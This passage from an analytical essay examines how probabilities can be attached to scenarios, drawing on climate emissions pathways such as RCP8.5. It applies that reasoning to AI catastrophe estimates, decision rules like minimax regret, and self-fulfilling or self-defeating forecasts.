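O'Neill proposed a compromise in which experts would give probabilities for outcomes within each storyline but not for the storylines themselves. Economic growth is hard to forecast partly because no one knows whether countries will lower or raise their trade barriers. A storyline in which the barriers come down removes that uncertainty, so experts can judge growth with more confidence. In the rule for overall estimates, O'Neill's proposal provides P(outcome | storyline) but not P(storyline).

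O'Neill tested the idea on population, using a forecast by demographers at IIASA, a research institute in Austria. The forecast consisted of many equally likely simulations. He took 1,000 of them and, for each storyline, kept only those that matched it. The A2 storyline describes high birth rates, high death rates and medium migration. He counted a rate as high if it was in the top third of the simulations, and found 32 simulations that met all the A2 conditions in both rich and poor regions.

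The IPCC had assumed 15 billion people in 2100 for A2. In the 32 simulations the median was about 11 billion and the 95% range was 7–15 billion, so the IPCC's figure was at the top of the range. O'Neill then combined the simulations with the emissions per person in four of the IPCC's A2 scenarios. This gave a 60% range of 18–27 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100, while the four original scenarios had 28–33 billion. All four were therefore improbably high even for an A2 world, however likely A2 itself was. This was mainly because demographers had changed their outlook for birth and death rates.

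The compromise still uses some arbitrary weights. O'Neill treated the four paths for emissions per person as equally likely, although he conceded that this assumption was not well founded.

van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, applied the same approach to more of the factors that drive emissions, including incomes, energy demand, oil resources and people's preferences between fuels. They found that without climate policy people could emit between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon over the century. That is about 2,900 to 9,200 billion tonnes of CO2. At the IPCC's current best estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, it would add between 1.3°C and 4.1°C of warming from CO2 alone.

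This range reflects both uncertainty within each storyline and differences between storylines. To judge whether 2,500 billion tonnes is a remote possibility, a reader still needs weights for the storylines. The whole range is also conditional on no climate policy, so it doesn't measure how likely governments are to adopt one.

### Attempts to estimate the weights

O'Neill's method is one way to obtain the missing weights. If twice as many simulations match one storyline as another, the first should be twice as likely, at least with respect to population. Of the 1,000 simulations, 32 matched A2, 14 matched B2, and 7 matched the population assumptions that A1 and B1 share. A2 therefore appears more than four times as likely as an A1 or B1 world.

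O'Neill put little trust in this result. A1 and B1 combine medium birth rates in rich countries with low ones in poor countries, a combination that is rare in the simulations because the demographers assumed that birth rates in different regions tend to move together. A weaker correlation would have produced different weights. A more basic problem is that only 53 of the 1,000 simulations match any of the storylines, so about 95% fall outside all four. This share depends on O'Neill's fairly strict definitions, but weights that added up to 100% across the storylines would still leave out most of what the demographers thought could happen.

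In *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by asking experts about ranges of emissions, which can cover every possibility. Many of the experts had worked on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. When people estimate a probability for each of several ranges, their answers often add up to more than 100%, so the researchers asked for comparisons instead. They divided possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and showed each expert all 15 pairs. For each pair, the expert divided a bar in two to show how much more likely one range was than the other. The researchers then calculated the probabilities that best fitted the 15 answers. They could also check whether the answers were consistent. For example, someone who thinks A is twice as likely as B, and B three times as likely as C, should think A six times as likely as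 C.

The researchers analysed answers from 66 experts in three studies. They asked the experts to assume that current trends continued and that climate policies were "mild, at best". The middle estimate was about 58 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2100. For SSP5, the storyline with heavy use of fossil fuels, modellers had given a range of 104–115 billion tonnes. Only three experts' medians fell in that range, and none were higher.

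The experts may still have given such high emissions more than a 5% chance. The middle half of a typical expert's distribution spanned about 52 billion tonnes. If it formed a bell curve around 58 billion, she would give emissions above 104 billion about a 12% chance, which an engineer planning a sea wall could not ignore.

The experts also disagreed widely. Nine had medians below 22 billion tonnes, and three of those were negative, meaning people would remove more CO2 than they emitted. Some experts refused to take part because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities, so the results come only from people willing to try. Participants may have been influenced by the scenarios they had helped to write. In the first two studies, they could see a chart of the pathways while they answered. A third study without the chart gave statistically similar results, but its 18 experts would still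 have known the pathways well.

The median for six economic models in a separate study was about 87 billion tonnes, one and a half times the experts' figure. Ho and colleagues suggest the experts may have been prone to groupthink. They also note that the models treated population and economic growth as independent, which may have widened their ranges.

The experts' figures for "mild" policies are also conditional likelihoods, because the question fixes the strength of climate policy. A scenario weight would also have to include the chance that policy becomes stronger. In the second study, ten experts estimated both the baseline and a realistic trajectory given actual national and international policies, including the Paris Agreement. Their median was 71 billion tonnes for the baseline and 57 billion for the realistic trajectory. The lower figure better reflects what the experts expected to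 happen, but it includes the political forecast that the IPCC had tried to avoid.

Huard and colleagues, in *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, used economic models to estimate how likely the pathways in the two previous sets were, including RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. Climate modellers had run these pathways from fixed CO2 concentrations, so the researchers worked out what emissions would have produced those concentrations. They then compared these with five sets of probabilistic emissions from four economic models. They found SSP5-8.5 unlikely after 2050, but the most likely pathway differed between models. They warn that they had few models, which did not all cover the same sources of emissions.

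Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the newest pathways, still give no probabilities. They cite several recent probabilistic forecasts of emissions, including a 2021 statistical forecast by Liu and Raftery, and say that such studies can provide valuable insights. But they object that the forecasts require subjective judgments that many other researchers don't share. Detlef van Vuuren co-wrote the 2008 study and the 2019 survey of experts, and O'Neill is also among the designers, so the group includes people who have tried to produce such probabilities.

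### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5, the predecessor of SSP5-8.5, is the best-known case of users giving a scenario a weight that its designers had not given it. When researchers published it in 2011, global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. In RCP8.5, CO2 emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that its designers chose it to represent the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. Other such scenarios had far lower emissions.

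(The 90th percentile here refers to published scenarios. It doesn't mean that emissions had a 10% chance of being higher, for the reason the IPCC gave in 2000.)

Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as the most likely result of carrying on as usual. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who design scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that researchers should stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. They also thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy became cheaper and coal use levelled off.

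Van Vuuren and colleagues accepted this argument in 2026. They describe the emissions in SSP5-8.5 as "implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends in emissions. Their replacement scenario, High, assumes that governments abandon current climate policies and that clean technology makes slower progress. Its emissions in 2100 are about a third higher than today's. They state that High is not a business-as-usual scenario. Hausfather and colleagues report preliminary estimates that High would lead to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, with a range of 2.5–4.4°C.

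In May 2026 Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC had made no such admission. The researchers who design scenarios for climate models had changed the scenarios, and a projection isn't wrong just because its scenario doesn't happen. But the public had often heard the RCP8.5 scenario described as a forecast, and anyone who took it as one could reasonably conclude that scientists had changed their minds about where the world was heading. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often interpreted the scenario as business as usual.

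The misreading also exaggerates how much progress the world has made. The new Medium pathway, which keeps policies as they were in 2025, would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5, but only 0.7°C less than the average of the scenarios without additional climate policy, which is about 3.5°C.

### Whether probabilities would have helped

RCP8.5 strongly supports Schneider's claim that users will assign their own probabilities to scenarios. Users had treated IS92a as the central scenario, and the IPCC warned in 2000 against choosing one, but many users still treated RCP8.5, which was near the top of the range, as the most likely scenario. A label such as "unlikely even without new climate policy" would have made that mistake much harder to defend, and it would not have required anyone to calculate an exact probability.

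There is less support for his claim that experts would have chosen better weights. To judge RCP8.5 accurately in 2011, they would have had to foresee how cheap solar power would become and how many governments would adopt climate policies. After a decade of rapid growth in emissions, a panel might well have given very high emissions a large weight. Some of the people who misread the scenario were experts in climate science, though not in energy. A panel on emissions would need experts on energy markets and politics, and even they might not have expected what happened.

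Grubler and Nakicenovic can fairly say that human decisions, which they thought experts could not forecast, did much to make RCP8.5 implausible. Falling costs are consistent with their view, since Hausfather and colleagues argue that government research and subsidies helped make solar power cheap. Studying an extreme scenario was also useful, because the range for the High scenario extends to 4.4°C and research on how a much hotter world would affect people is still relevant. Scientists might have done less of this research if a panel had declared RCP8.5 very unlikely in 2011.

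But a panel could revise its weights every year. The modelling for the previous set of pathways took about five years, from 2015 to 2020, and some assumptions were out of date by the time the results arrived. Revising the weights wouldn't require repeating that work, because the warming expected on each pathway doesn't depend on how likely the pathway is. The panel would have to publish the weights separately from the projections, with a date, so that readers could replace them. This would reduce the harm from a poor forecast, though some readers would keep quoting the old one.

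Scenario designers also can't entirely avoid judging likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues ruled out pathways with a negligible chance of occurring. They wanted High to be "as high as plausible" and Very Low to be "as low as plausible", and they expect people to consider both less likely than the pathways in between. These are probability judgments without numbers. Publishing them in a short table beside the pathways would help somewhat to prevent another scenario from being misused as RCP8.5 was, and would require no more precision than the designers already claim.

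Even the critics of RCP8.5 use implicit weights. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that technology and policy have reduced "expected" warming by about 0.7°C. They use the average of the old baselines for what people should have expected before, which gives each baseline equal weight. They use the Medium pathway for what people should expect now, although its designers say it should not be considered the most likely. Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know where the world was heading, but measuring progress requires some estimate of that, and the average of the baselines is easier to defend than RCP8.5.

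## Conditional figures or one overall figure for AI catastrophe

Different users of AI catastrophe estimates need different figures, as do users of climate estimates. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs to know how likely high emissions are, but a government deciding whether to cut emissions does not.

### What each user needs

Take the assessor who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% in an unrestrained race, 8% under voluntary safeguards and 2% under enforced international limits. Her weights of 30%, 60% and 10% give an overall estimate of 11%. (These figures are invented, and so are the costs and savings in the examples below.)

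Suppose a treaty body can impose limits, and developers will race if it doesn't. The only probabilities it needs for its decision are the 20% risk of catastrophe in a race and the 2% risk under limits. If a catastrophe would cost L and the limits would cost C, the expected loss is 0.20L in a race and 0.02L + C under limits. Limits are therefore worth imposing if they cost less than 18% of the loss from a catastrophe. If that loss is $10 trillion, they are worth imposing at any cost below $1.8 trillion. The 2% must be the risk if someone chooses to impose limits, not the risk in worlds that happen to have them.

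If the treaty body compared the 2% with the overall 11%, it would wrongly conclude that limits are worth only 9% of the loss, and would reject limits that cost 12%. The 11% is lower than the 20% partly because it includes a chance that the treaty body itself will act.

If the body doesn't know what developers would do without limits, it needs to weight the possibilities by their likelihood. The assessor thinks voluntary safeguards are twice as likely as a race, so the risk without limits is 12%, and limits are worth 10% of the loss from a catastrophe. These weights cover only what other people will do if the body doesn't impose limits.

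Growiec and Prettner find that a social planner choosing whether to build transformative AI would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. The planner might accept the risk only if people's wellbeing could rise without limit as they grew richer, because the expected gains could then outweigh the loss. Two treaty bodies could therefore accept the same estimates of 20% and 2% and still disagree about limits, because they place different values on what AI might bring.

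An insurer can't choose the pathway, so it needs the overall figure of 11%. Suppose it sells a policy that pays $100 million after a catastrophe that kills a million people. The expected payout is $11 million. If the insurer used the conditional figure of 2%, it would charge $2 million and lose $9 million on average. If it used the conditional figure of 20%, a competitor could undercut it. When governments announce treaty talks and the assessor's overall estimate falls to 6.8%, the insurer should cut its price.

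A city is in much the same position. Suppose it can spend $5 million on backup controls for its water and power, which would save it $60 million in a catastrophe. The expected saving is $12 million in a race, $4.8 million under voluntary safeguards and $1.2 million under limits. The city can't decide from these conditional figures alone, because the controls are worth buying only in a race. At an overall risk of 11%, the expected saving is $6.6 million, so it should buy them. At 6.8%, the expected saving is $4.1 million, so it shouldn't.

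But the city may need more than the overall figure. If a catastrophe in a race would overwhelm the backup controls, the controls would help only on the other two pathways, which contribute 5 of the 11 percentage points. The expected saving would then be $3 million, so the city would waste its money if it relied on the 11%.

Some users can change how likely each pathway is but can't choose one. Suppose a government can cause the shift in the assessor's weights by proposing treaty talks. The proposal lowers the overall risk from 11% to 6.8%, so it is worth up to 4.2% of the loss from a catastrophe. To work this out, the government needs the conditional figures and two sets of weights, one with the proposal and one without.

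| User | What it can decide | What it needs from the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body facing a race | Whether to impose limits | 20% and 2% |
| Government that can start talks | Whether to make some pathways more likely | 11% without talks and 6.8% with them |
| Insurer | Its prices | 11% |
| City | How well to protect itself | 11%, and how much each pathway adds to it |

An assessor who publishes for all of these readers can't satisfy them with a single number.

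Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, argue that a decision maker can learn little from a single figure of 20% about whether an action would change the risk. For example, the risk might be 38% without limits on AI and 2% with them, if limits are as likely as not, or it might be 20% either way. Limits would be worth 36% of the loss from a catastrophe in the first case and nothing in the second.

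They think decision makers have underused forecasts partly for this reason. They recommend that forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. Their report is about when human-level AI will arrive, but the argument also applies to catastrophe. Because the report synthesizes existing work, it adds reasoning on this point but no new data. Language models drafted most of it, and researchers checked it. The reasoning is sound for readers who can act on the risk. It doesn't help the insurer, who can't change the 20% and only wants to know whether it is right.

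### Objections to copying the climate model

The Centre for Future Generations cites the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of climate scenarios, as a precedent for its AI scenarios, and notes that the pathways combine narratives with carefully modelled figures. The narratives are much easier to copy in AI scenarios than the figures, because two experts who estimate the risk under "enforced limits" may imagine different inspectors, penalties and exemptions for armies, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country.

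Authors can make "enforced limits" less vague by listing provisions, such as a cap on the computing power for any one system, a right of inspection and a start date. They can also ask several readers which of a dozen imagined futures fit the description, and rewrite it if the readers disagree. An overall estimate avoids part of the problem, because people can recognise a catastrophe without agreeing on which pathway led to it. But an expert who arrives at 11% by thinking about what governments will do has relied on equally vague pathways without showing them to anyone.

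A more serious objection is that experts disagree about AI technology as much as about policy. The top of the IPCC's very likely range for climate sensitivity, 2–5°C, is two and a half times the bottom. Nobody has narrowed estimates of AI risk nearly as far. Convergence Analysis describes a forecasting tournament in which experts and skilled general forecasters debated for months, with incentives to persuade each other, and still failed to converge on AI risk. This fits what *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014) defines as deep uncertainty, where the parties to a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely the key inputs are.

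Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 2% in a race and 0.2% under limits, while a pessimist puts it at 60% and 6% (invented figures). An assessment that covered both views would report 2–60% for a race and 0.2–6% under limits. Because these ranges overlap, a minister might reasonably ask how separating the pathways had helped her.

She would learn more if the assessment kept each expert's two figures together. The optimist and the pessimist both think that limits would remove nine-tenths of the risk. The optimist thinks limits are worth 1.8% of the loss from a catastrophe, and the pessimist thinks they are worth 54%, so both would support limits that cost 1% of that loss. Only the pessimist would support limits that cost 10%, and only better evidence about the technology could settle that disagreement. An overall estimate wouldn't remove it, and would add another disagreement about politics.

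The number of scenarios also grows quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield, in work reviewed by Convergence Analysis, described the development of AI with five factors and got 486 combinations. They assessed European competition law against each factor separately, which is manageable but misses interactions between factors. For example, people might generally prefer advanced AI to arrive later, but prefer it sooner if it were easy to make safe.

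*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes to generate thousands of scenarios by computer and look for policies that do well in almost all of them. That would handle the large number of scenarios, but someone would first have to write a believable model of how governments and developers behave. Without one, a panel can at least leave out distinctions that wouldn't change a decision. If the risk is 18% in a race between two countries and 22% in a race between five, a treaty body considering limits that cost 5% of the loss from a catastrophe doesn't need separate figures for the two races, because both risks are well above 5%.

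Critics can also say that conditional figures let authors avoid accountability. An author who publishes only the 20%, 8% and 2% never has to say what she expects. If the world avoids a race, she can say that the conditions for the danger she described never arose. She could also be privately certain of a race while letting a ministry quote her reassuring 2%. She can address this by also publishing her weights as a forecast under her own name, which the insurer can use even if the treaty body ignores it. A panel that can't agree on weights could publish each member's, though the criticism still applies if its members refuse.

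Finally, governments have to compare AI with floods, pandemics and war, and they can't easily rank a danger that has three different probabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment requires a likelihood for each risk and excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers several possible futures to plan for, but officials still need one number for the risk assessment.

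This objection is correct, and the number has to be an overall estimate. The estimate for nuclear war already includes a forecast of what governments will do, so comparing it with the risk from AI given a race would be unfair. But ranking risks by size doesn't show where to spend money. Suppose the risk is 11% for an AI catastrophe and 5% for an equally bad pandemic, and a billion dollars would lower the first by 0.1 percentage points or the second by 0.5 (invented figures). The government would do five times as much good by spending the money on pandemics. To know this, it needs conditional figures, meaning estimates of each risk with and without the spending.

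A high rank doesn't guarantee good preparation either. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The government's plans still didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

### When the weights change the best policy

Users who can't choose the pathway sometimes need only a rough idea of how likely each pathway is. Suppose a small country can't influence which pathway the world follows but can protect itself. Backup systems for power, water and hospitals would halve its losses in a catastrophe. Full hardening, which means rebuilding those services to work without outside help, would cut them by nine-tenths.

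The table gives the total expected cost of each option, as a percentage of the loss the country would suffer in a catastrophe if it had not prepared. Backups cost 1.5% of that loss and full hardening costs 6%. In a race, for example, backups leave an expected loss of 10% (half of 20%), so the total is 11.5%.

| Option (all figures invented) | Race | Voluntary safeguards | Enforced limits |
|---|---|---|---|
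| No preparation | 20.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Backups | 11.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Full hardening | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.2 |

Suppose first that the country can't afford full hardening. Backups leave it 8.5 points better off in a race and 2.5 points better off under voluntary safeguards, but half a point worse off under enforced limits. They are the better choice as long as the country gives enforced limits less than an 83% chance, however it splits the remaining probability between the other two. People with very different political forecasts can therefore all recommend backups. The assessor put the chance of enforced limits at 10% before the treaty talks and 40% afterwards, and backups are the better choice at both figures.

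If backups cost only 0.5% of the loss, they would be better on all three pathways, and the country could ignore the weights. Decision theorists would then call making no preparations a "dominated" option. Dominitz and Manski (2025) write in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers agree on discarding dominated options, but that there is no single best way to choose among the rest.

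Now suppose the country can afford full hardening. Each option then has the lowest expected cost on one pathway, so the choice depends on the weights given to the pathways. With weights of 30%, 60% and 10%, backups have an expected cost of 7.0 and full hardening 7.1. If the assessor moves three percentage points from voluntary safeguards to a race, full hardening has a slightly lower expected cost than backups. With her weights after the treaty talks, backups are clearly better, at 4.9 against 6.7.

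A panel can still make the country's decision easier by calculating the chance of a race at which the better option changes. If enforced limits have a 10% chance, full hardening is better when the chance of a race is above about 32%. The country then has to judge only whether the chance is above or below that threshold. If it is close to the threshold, choosing the wrong option would make little difference, because the two options have nearly the same expected cost there.

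### Minimax regret

If the country can't agree even on rough weights, it can use a rule that doesn't need them. The regret of an option on a given pathway is the difference between its cost and the cost of the best option on that pathway. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regrets for the small country are:

| Option (all figures invented) | Race | Voluntary safeguards | Enforced limits | Largest regret |
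|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 12.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Backups | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Full hardening | 0 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Under this rule, the country chooses backups. If a race occurs, full hardening will have been the better choice, but by only 3.5 points.

A different rule, maximin, selects the option with the best worst case. Here that is full hardening, with a maximum loss of 8 points, compared with 11.5 for backups. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they give the same answer only in special cases. Maximin depends entirely on the race column here and ignores what the country would waste on the other pathways. Sarma and colleagues similarly criticize extreme precaution because people can defend almost any extra spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

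Climate economists have used minimax regret for this kind of problem. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes a 2017 study by Cai, Golub and Hertel, who used minimax regret to choose investments in agricultural research across the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. This let them recommend a level of spending without saying how likely each pathway was. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule to climate policy, with 100 model structures as the possible states of the world. It also considers choosing the policy with the lowest average regret.

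Choosing the option with the lowest average regret still uses weights, because it counts every pathway equally. The cost of the best option on each pathway is the same whatever the country chooses, so the option with the lowest average regret is always the one with the lowest average cost.

Minimax regret also depends heavily on which pathways the authors include. Suppose they add a fourth, in which developers abandon even basic precautions and the risk is 40%. The costs on that pathway are 40 with no preparation, 21.5 with backups and 10 with full hardening. The largest regret for backups rises to 11.5, while the largest for full hardening stays at 4.2, so the rule now selects full hardening. Adding the pathway changes the country's policy even if everyone thinks it has a one-in-a-thousand chance, because the rule doesn't weight pathways by probability.

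### Robust decision making

RAND's robust decision making uses scenarios to improve a policy as well as to choose one. Analysts calculate how a proposed policy would perform in many possible futures, often thousands. They look for the conditions under which it fails, then revise the policy and test it again.

In an early application, Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions in 1,611 possible futures. A carbon tax alone worked best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily. Otherwise, a tax combined with subsidies for clean technology worked better. A government could then ask which of these conditions it expected, without needing a probability for each future.

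The small country can do the same with three pathways. Suppose it will tolerate a regret of up to 3 points. Backups would lead to more regret than that in a race, and so would full hardening under enforced limits. So the country makes a new plan to build backups now and complete the hardening only if a race begins. Waiting raises the total cost of the work from 6% of the loss to 6.5%.

| Plan (regret in points, all figures invented) | Race | Voluntary safeguards | Enforced limits |
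|---|---|---|---|
| Backups only | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full hardening now | 0 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Backups now, hardening if a race begins | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The same plan, if half of race catastrophes come before the hardening is complete | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the country finishes the hardening in time, the new plan passes the test on every pathway. It is also cheaper than backups alone in a race and costs the same on the other two pathways, so anyone who expects the hardening to be finished in time has no reason to prefer backups alone. The last row shows what happens if the country is too slow. In a race, the new plan is worse than backups alone if more than three-eighths of catastrophes would come before the hardening is complete.

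Acting too late is a serious worry with AI. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching for signs that plans need to change, but they warn that many preparations may not be ready in time if AI advances as fast as some developers expect. They also note that AI systems have already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. A plan that relies on the country acting once a race begins therefore includes a forecast of how quickly its government will act.

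This is a reason to start early on measures that help in most futures. For governments, Sarma and colleagues suggest technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. They contrast these with strategies that make sense only on particular timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements, which depend on advanced AI arriving soon.

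Mengesha and colleagues have tried to find such measures systematically. They considered four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological attacks and in cyberattacks. They aimed to cover eight scenarios per threat, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm was intended. They rated what governments could do in each scenario and ranked the measures under several decision rules. Under one rule, they counted any measure that helps without serious side effects, and under another, only measures that stop a crisis outright.

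Most of the rules ranked the measures in nearly the same order, with mobilising government institutions and joint international action at or near the top. If this held up, a government could begin work before deciding how much risk to accept. But the pilot covered only 13 of 65 possible measures. The researchers rated these themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they say the ranking is tentative. The rules also agree partly because they all require the same effectiveness rating to be at least middling.

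The ranking still involves weights. Each measure's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes the rule, so every scenario counts equally, which can bias the results. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats. They try to prevent this bias by covering all combinations of their three questions, but different questions would produce different scenarios and perhaps a different ranking.

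One of their rules also gave a very different result. When they counted only measures that stop a crisis outright, the mobilisation of institutions passed in just 4% of scenarios, while the containment of deployed AI systems passed in 32%, the highest share. Before spending heavily on containment, a government would have to ask how likely the scenarios are in that third or so where it is decisive. Convergence Analysis likewise concludes that if no strategy works in every scenario, people have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

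## When a published warning changes the risk

A government that reads an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe may act on it and so change that probability. Social scientists call a forecast reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of what it forecasts. An author who ignores this may publish a figure that was correct when she wrote it but is wrong a month later.

### Forecasts that come true or fail because people believe them

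In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton named one kind of forecast that affects its own outcome. He imagines a sound bank in 1932 that fails because a rumour of its insolvency makes depositors rush to withdraw their money. Anyone who spread the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that it was true. Merton contrasts this with predictions about nature, such as those of the return of Halley's comet, which don't affect its orbit.

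Merton's other examples include a war that two nations believe is inevitable. Each treats the other's preparations as a threat and adds to its own stockpiles, until the expectation of war helps to cause one. In a footnote he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can prove wrong because drivers take other roads after hearing it.

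The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can defeat itself, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). Suppose a forecaster announces that wheat will be expensive next year. Farmers plant more wheat and the price falls. If she expects this and announces a lower price, farmers plant less and the price rises, so it can seem that she will be wrong whatever she announces.

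### A figure that is still correct after people react

Two papers published in 1954 showed that she need not be. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered market prices, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. Both start from a function R that gives the actual outcome for each forecast. If P is the published figure, the outcome is R(P), and the forecast is correct if:

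P = R(P)

A figure that satisfies this equation is a fixed point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) states the main result, that a fixed point exists if R is continuous and bounded. "Continuous" means that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the outcome jump.

The proof is simple for a single probability. The actual risk can't be below a published figure of 0% or above a published figure of 100%. So if the actual risk changes without jumps as the published figure rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

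As an invented example, suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if nobody publishes an estimate, and that every percentage point in a published estimate prompts enough caution to lower the risk by half a point:

R(P) = 0.20 − 0.5P

Suppose the risk is 20% if no estimate is published, and people's reaction to a published estimate of P lowers it to 0.20 − 0.5P. An author who publishes 20% will be wrong, because the risk will fall to 10%. If she publishes 10%, people will react less and the risk will be 15%. Her estimate is correct only if P = 0.20 − 0.5P, which gives P = 0.20/1.5, or about 13.3%.

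She could find this figure by trial and error if people reacted quickly and she could revise her estimate. If she published 20%, the risk would fall to 10%. Publishing 10% would then raise it to 15%, and further revisions would give 12.5%, 13.75%, and so on towards 13.3%. But this works only because people's reaction is fairly weak. If each published point lowered the risk by 1.5 points, the fixed point would be 8%, and her revisions would move away from it. Publishing 9% would lead to a risk of 6.5%, publishing 6.5% would lead to 10.25%, and publishing 10.25% would lead to about 4.6%.

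The other way to find the fixed point is to know R in advance. Palacio-Vera points out that this is very demanding, because R depends on how far people believe the forecaster. If people in the example only half believed her and so reacted half as strongly, the fixed point would be 16% instead of 13.3%. A correct figure can therefore exist even if nobody can discover it.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that public prediction has the same main difficulties as private prediction, where nobody else sees the forecast. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later studied a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

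The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon's proof should not have used continuous variables, because votes come in whole numbers and so an election result can't vary smoothly with a poll. He also doubted that mathematics alone can establish what is possible in the world. And he thought the proof was redundant, since experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true.

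The continuity complaint matters little for a large electorate. If one voter in ten million changes her mind, the result jumps by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, so a forecast can still be correct to within any margin that matters. The complaint is much more serious for AI, where a handful of governments could each change the risk by several percentage points. A fixed point may still exist if a slightly higher published figure makes each government slightly more likely to act, because the overall risk would then change smoothly. That depends on how governments behave, which supports Aubert's second complaint. His third doesn't help with AI catastrophe, because there is no series of past forecasts to show that a correct one is possible.

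### When no single figure is correct

Suppose governments have agreed to impose limits on AI if an official panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. The risk is 20% without limits and 2% with them (all figures invented). If the panel publishes 20%, governments impose limits and the risk is 2%. If it publishes 2%, they do nothing and the risk is 20%. Because the risk drops from 20% to 2% at the threshold, any published figure below 10% is too low and any figure of 10% or more is too high.

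The panel can avoid the problem by publishing two estimates of the risk, 20% without limits and 2% with them. If governments respond to the 20% estimate by imposing limits, the risk is then 2%, as the panel said. The 20% estimate is still correct because it describes the risk had they not acted.

The single figure fails partly because governments misread it. They treat the panel's overall estimate as the risk if they do nothing, but the estimate already includes a forecast of what they will do. A government that understood this could read "2%, because you will impose limits" and then impose them. But to understand this, the government would need to know the risk without limits, which is one of the two conditional figures.

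Such thresholds are plausible. Officials often need a rule about when to act, and a round number is easy to write into one. Even without a formal rule, a newspaper might report 10% as "one in ten" and ignore 9%.

### Calibration by coin toss

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass many tests of accuracy even in cases like this, if she can choose her forecast at random. His work is in performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they predict.

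In the example, the panel could publish a figure just under 10% with probability 44% and one just over 10% with probability 56%. Governments would then impose limits 56% of the time. The average risk would be 0.44 × 20% + 0.56 × 2%, or about 10%, which matches the average published figure. The forecasts would be calibrated, meaning the predicted event would happen as often as the panel said.

These forecasts would also be nearly useless. The panel would always publish about 10%, but the actual risk would be either 20% or 2%. A reader could tell which only by knowing the threshold and checking which side of it the figure was on. Perdomo allows any test that changes smoothly with the published figure. Such tests treat 9.99% and 10.01% as almost the same forecast, so they can't detect that one comes before a risk of 20% and the other a risk of 2%.

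In Perdomo's own, even more extreme example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the published figure if that figure is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed point exists. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and a very slightly higher figure passes every smooth test, but her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. The average squared difference between her forecasts and the outcomes, the usual measure of error, is about as large as it could be. She would do far better by publishing 0% or 100%, because the outcome would then match her forecast 99% of the time.

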